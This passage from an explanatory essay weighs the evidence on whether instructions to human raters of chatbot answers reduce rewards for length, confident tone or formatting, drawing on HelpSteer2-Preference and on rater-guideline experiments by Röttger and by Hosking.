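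Wang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, writing that the results suggested the "effectiveness" of their guidance to focus on substance. The language model classified only 5.9 percent of the reasons as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, and only 1.4 percent as discussing whether the answer matched the user's own views or style.

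But the reasons show only what raters were willing to write, in words the guidelines supplied. Only 0.3 percent of the reasons were about how authoritative an answer sounded, while 63.7 percent were about how informative it was. A rater won over by a confident tone would probably also write "more informative", and might believe it. Wang and colleagues also had no group that worked without the guidance, so raters might cite style just as rarely without it.

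### Experiments that varied the instructions

Unlike the HelpSteer comparisons, the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues had random groups label the same posts under different instructions. Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, but a short definition didn't. This is good evidence that the amount of detail in guidelines can change what raters do, and that a single added sentence may change very little. Changing "choose the better answer" to "choose the better answer and ignore length" is closer to the short definition than to detailed guidelines.

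Their result has limits as evidence about chatbot answers. Röttger and colleagues measured agreement, which shows that raters read the rules the same way but not that they read them as the researchers intended. Their raters also weren't tempted by length or formatting, since tweets are all short and layout doesn't make any label look better. A rater comparing a padded answer with a brief one has to follow the rule even when the padded answer makes a better first impression, which may be harder than applying a definition.

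The error list in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues is more relevant here, because it made raters' scores for model-written answers reflect the errors more closely. However, the list added a step to the task, while a rewritten guideline changes only what raters are supposed to value. The list also had no rule against rewarding length, confidence or layout.

None of this work compares raters given a rule on length, confidence or formatting with similar raters who judged the same answers over the same period without it. For length, OpenAI's budget instruction comes closest, but it had no comparison group. For confidence and formatting, these projects don't include even an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. Developers and vendors may have run such tests privately. They already have the raters and both versions of the instructions, and the planted pairs would cost little next to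 a normal batch of ratings.
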